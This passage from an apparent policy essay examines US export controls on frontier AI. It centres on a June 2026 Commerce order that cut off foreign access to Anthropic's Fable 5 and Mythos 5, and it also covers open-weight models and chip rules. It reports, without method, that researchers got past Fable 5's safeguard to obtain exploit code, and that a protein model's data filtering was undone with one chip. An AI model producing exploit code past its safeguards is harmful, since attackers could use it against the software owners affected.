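That is about one forty-fifth of the threshold. Training Evo 2 on the viruses its developers left out would have changed what the model could do with a human virus but barely changed the total compute. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on the same amount of text, so a compute threshold would treat them as equally dangerous.

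One advantage of counting calculations is that a developer can do it before training starts. A regulator could use the count to decide which large models to test, and use the tests to decide which ones to control. The regulator would need another way to find small specialist models.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. US citizens and permanent residents could still use the models.

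Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness in a safeguard was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported the weakness. They had prompted Fable 5, the public version, to find several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

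Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed no capability that other models lacked. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could test the competitors' models themselves. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

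Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, it let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had considered the risk that the model might be diverted to someone else and was satisfied with the safeguards. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

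Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and repair them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique, but the settlement inconvenienced honest programmers because the classifier interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

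### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence. BIS has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. According to Just Security, this one was broader than any before it.

Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach such services. But the order applied equally to a programmer in Canada, which the rule doesn't list.

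Both grounds also depend on whether a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might control:

| Object of control | Who would be affected | Fit with earlier export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives a copy, including foreign staff who handle it | Closest |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, if an answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
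| Any use of a hosted model | Every foreign user | Weakest |

The June order belongs in the last row. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have made little sense if BIS already had that power.

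The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model lets a foreign company copy its abilities by distillation, which Kaunismaa and colleagues showed can partly work. The argument is legally weak, according to the Harvard Law Review, because giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

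One customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access. Legion called the harm immediate, irreparable and a threat to its existence, according to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, but that didn't settle whether the order had been lawful.

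In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked what evidence Commerce had used, whether it had followed the required process for controlling an emerging technology, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

That last question is about marginal risk. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* distinguishes between controlling only new capabilities and controlling any sensitive capability, even one other models already have. Under the first approach, Commerce would have needed to show the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. The second could cover nearly every leading model.

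### Checking users before a rule requires it

A developer can't sort its users by a characteristic it doesn't check. An IP address suggests where someone is but not their citizenship, and a foreign citizen with permanent residence counts as a US person under the rules. Anthropic could have collected proof of nationality from every customer in advance, but this would have been expensive and intrusive for a product that most people use for ordinary work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such controls.

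The exemption of 26 June was easier to apply because Anthropic and the government could work from a list of organisations. The partners' foreign employees kept access through their employers, so nobody had to distinguish them from their American colleagues. The same approach excludes independent researchers and small firms, who already find it harder to join trusted-access programmes.

BIS used a similar shortcut in a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

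This rule sorts customers by where the company is based, which a data centre can check much more easily than each user's nationality. It also places the condition on the chips, which someone has to ship, so BIS doesn't have to treat every remote session as an export. But the rule covers computing power, not the use of an AI model that a US company hosts.

Nationality is a rough guide to who is dangerous. The June order kept out Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein pointed out that the company might need some of them to repair the safeguards. An American criminal would have met the order's nationality requirement. Nationality is somewhat relevant if the main danger is a foreign intelligence service, but a developer worried about extortion or a homemade virus learns more from a person's work, training and reason for asking.

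### When a regulator doubts the safeguards

The Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5. Because the two versions share weights, a regulator who distrusts the classifiers may conclude that releasing the restricted version is much like releasing the unrestricted one.

Commerce then allowed the more dangerous version back first. From 26 to 30 June, trusted partners could use Mythos 5, while nobody could use the heavily restricted Fable 5. The government was more willing to rely on a list of known organisations than on a public-facing classifier, even though, according to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

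A developer that depends on restrictions therefore faces a risk from officials as well as from attackers. If officials lose confidence in one safeguard, they may shut off the whole model, even for people who use it to write letters or study history. They would have less reason to shut off a public model whose weights lacked the capability, because bypassing its safeguards could not unlock that capability. They could limit their order to the specialist version.

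But that would require officials to believe the evidence of removal, which is as technical as the evidence about classifiers. It would also require a filter that removes hacking skills without ruining the model's programming ability, and nobody has shown one. An easier protection is to agree in advance on how to judge a bypass. Anthropic is developing a scale for ranking bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly so that governments know when a weakness is serious enough to act on. If Commerce had accepted such a scale before June, the argument over the Amazon report might have been about how to score the bypass instead of about a recall.

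### What controls can still do about open weights

The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. According to Lawfare, the company advertised it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. US officials could switch off Fable 5 with a letter to one company, but they had no way to recall GLM-5.2 once its weights had been downloaded.

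In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint because training a leading model takes large numbers of them. Serving a model as large as Kimi K3 to thousands of customers also takes many chips, so the November rule could make that harder for some Chinese companies even when the weights are free.

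Export controls mostly delay the spread of technology. According to an article in Just Security, they still impose real costs and delays in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but they can't determine which country leads in AI while developers everywhere share and adapt open models.

Chip controls can do much less about small biological models. Maiwald and colleagues needed only one chip to undo the filtering of a protein model, and no limit on large data centres would prevent that. Controls on such models would have to cover the most dangerous data before anyone trains on it, or the weights before anyone publishes them.
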